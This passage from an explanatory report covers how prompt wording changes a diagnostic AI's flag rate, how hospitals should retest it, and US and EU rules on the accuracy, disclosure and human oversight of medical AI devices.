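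Changing the instructions also moves the operating point. A model told to mention any possible concern will flag more cases than one told to mention only what would change treatment today, but only testing can show how many more and how often the extra flags are right. A hospital that tries many wordings should retest the best one on new cases, because the top result among 20 wordings on one set of cases will be partly due to luck. It also has to define in advance what counts as a positive answer, for example, whether a list of six possible diagnoses counts if the right one is fifth. The hospital should test again whenever the wording or the model version changes.

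### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US rules require error rates to be disclosed for several kinds of radiology AI. For software that prioritises scans, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires test results that include diagnostic accuracy, confidence intervals and a breakdown by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. For software that assesses possible cancers, the Code's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* states that the clinical user makes the diagnostic and management decisions. The label for this software must also describe the intended reading protocol, according to AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2060*.

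Hospitals have to use a tool's disclosed sensitivity and specificity to calculate what share of its flags would be correct at their own prevalence. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists a triage tool for pneumothorax with 94.2% sensitivity and 90.8% specificity, measured on 619 X-rays, 139 of them positive. About 75% of its flags were correct in that sample, but only about 9% would be correct if 1% of X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Evidence that AI devices benefit patients is much scarcer than accuracy figures. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness.

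Some US decision support software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition, according to FDA guidance (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. For other software, the FDA will consider time pressure and the degree of automation when judging whether independent review is possible, according to the National Law Review. This could make a sepsis alert harder to exempt.

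The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems and that the instructions state how accurate the systems are. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until then, the main EU law on a diagnostic AI's accuracy is the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. It requires manufacturers to state the limits of accuracy of diagnostic devices, but it has no general rule that a physician must review the output.
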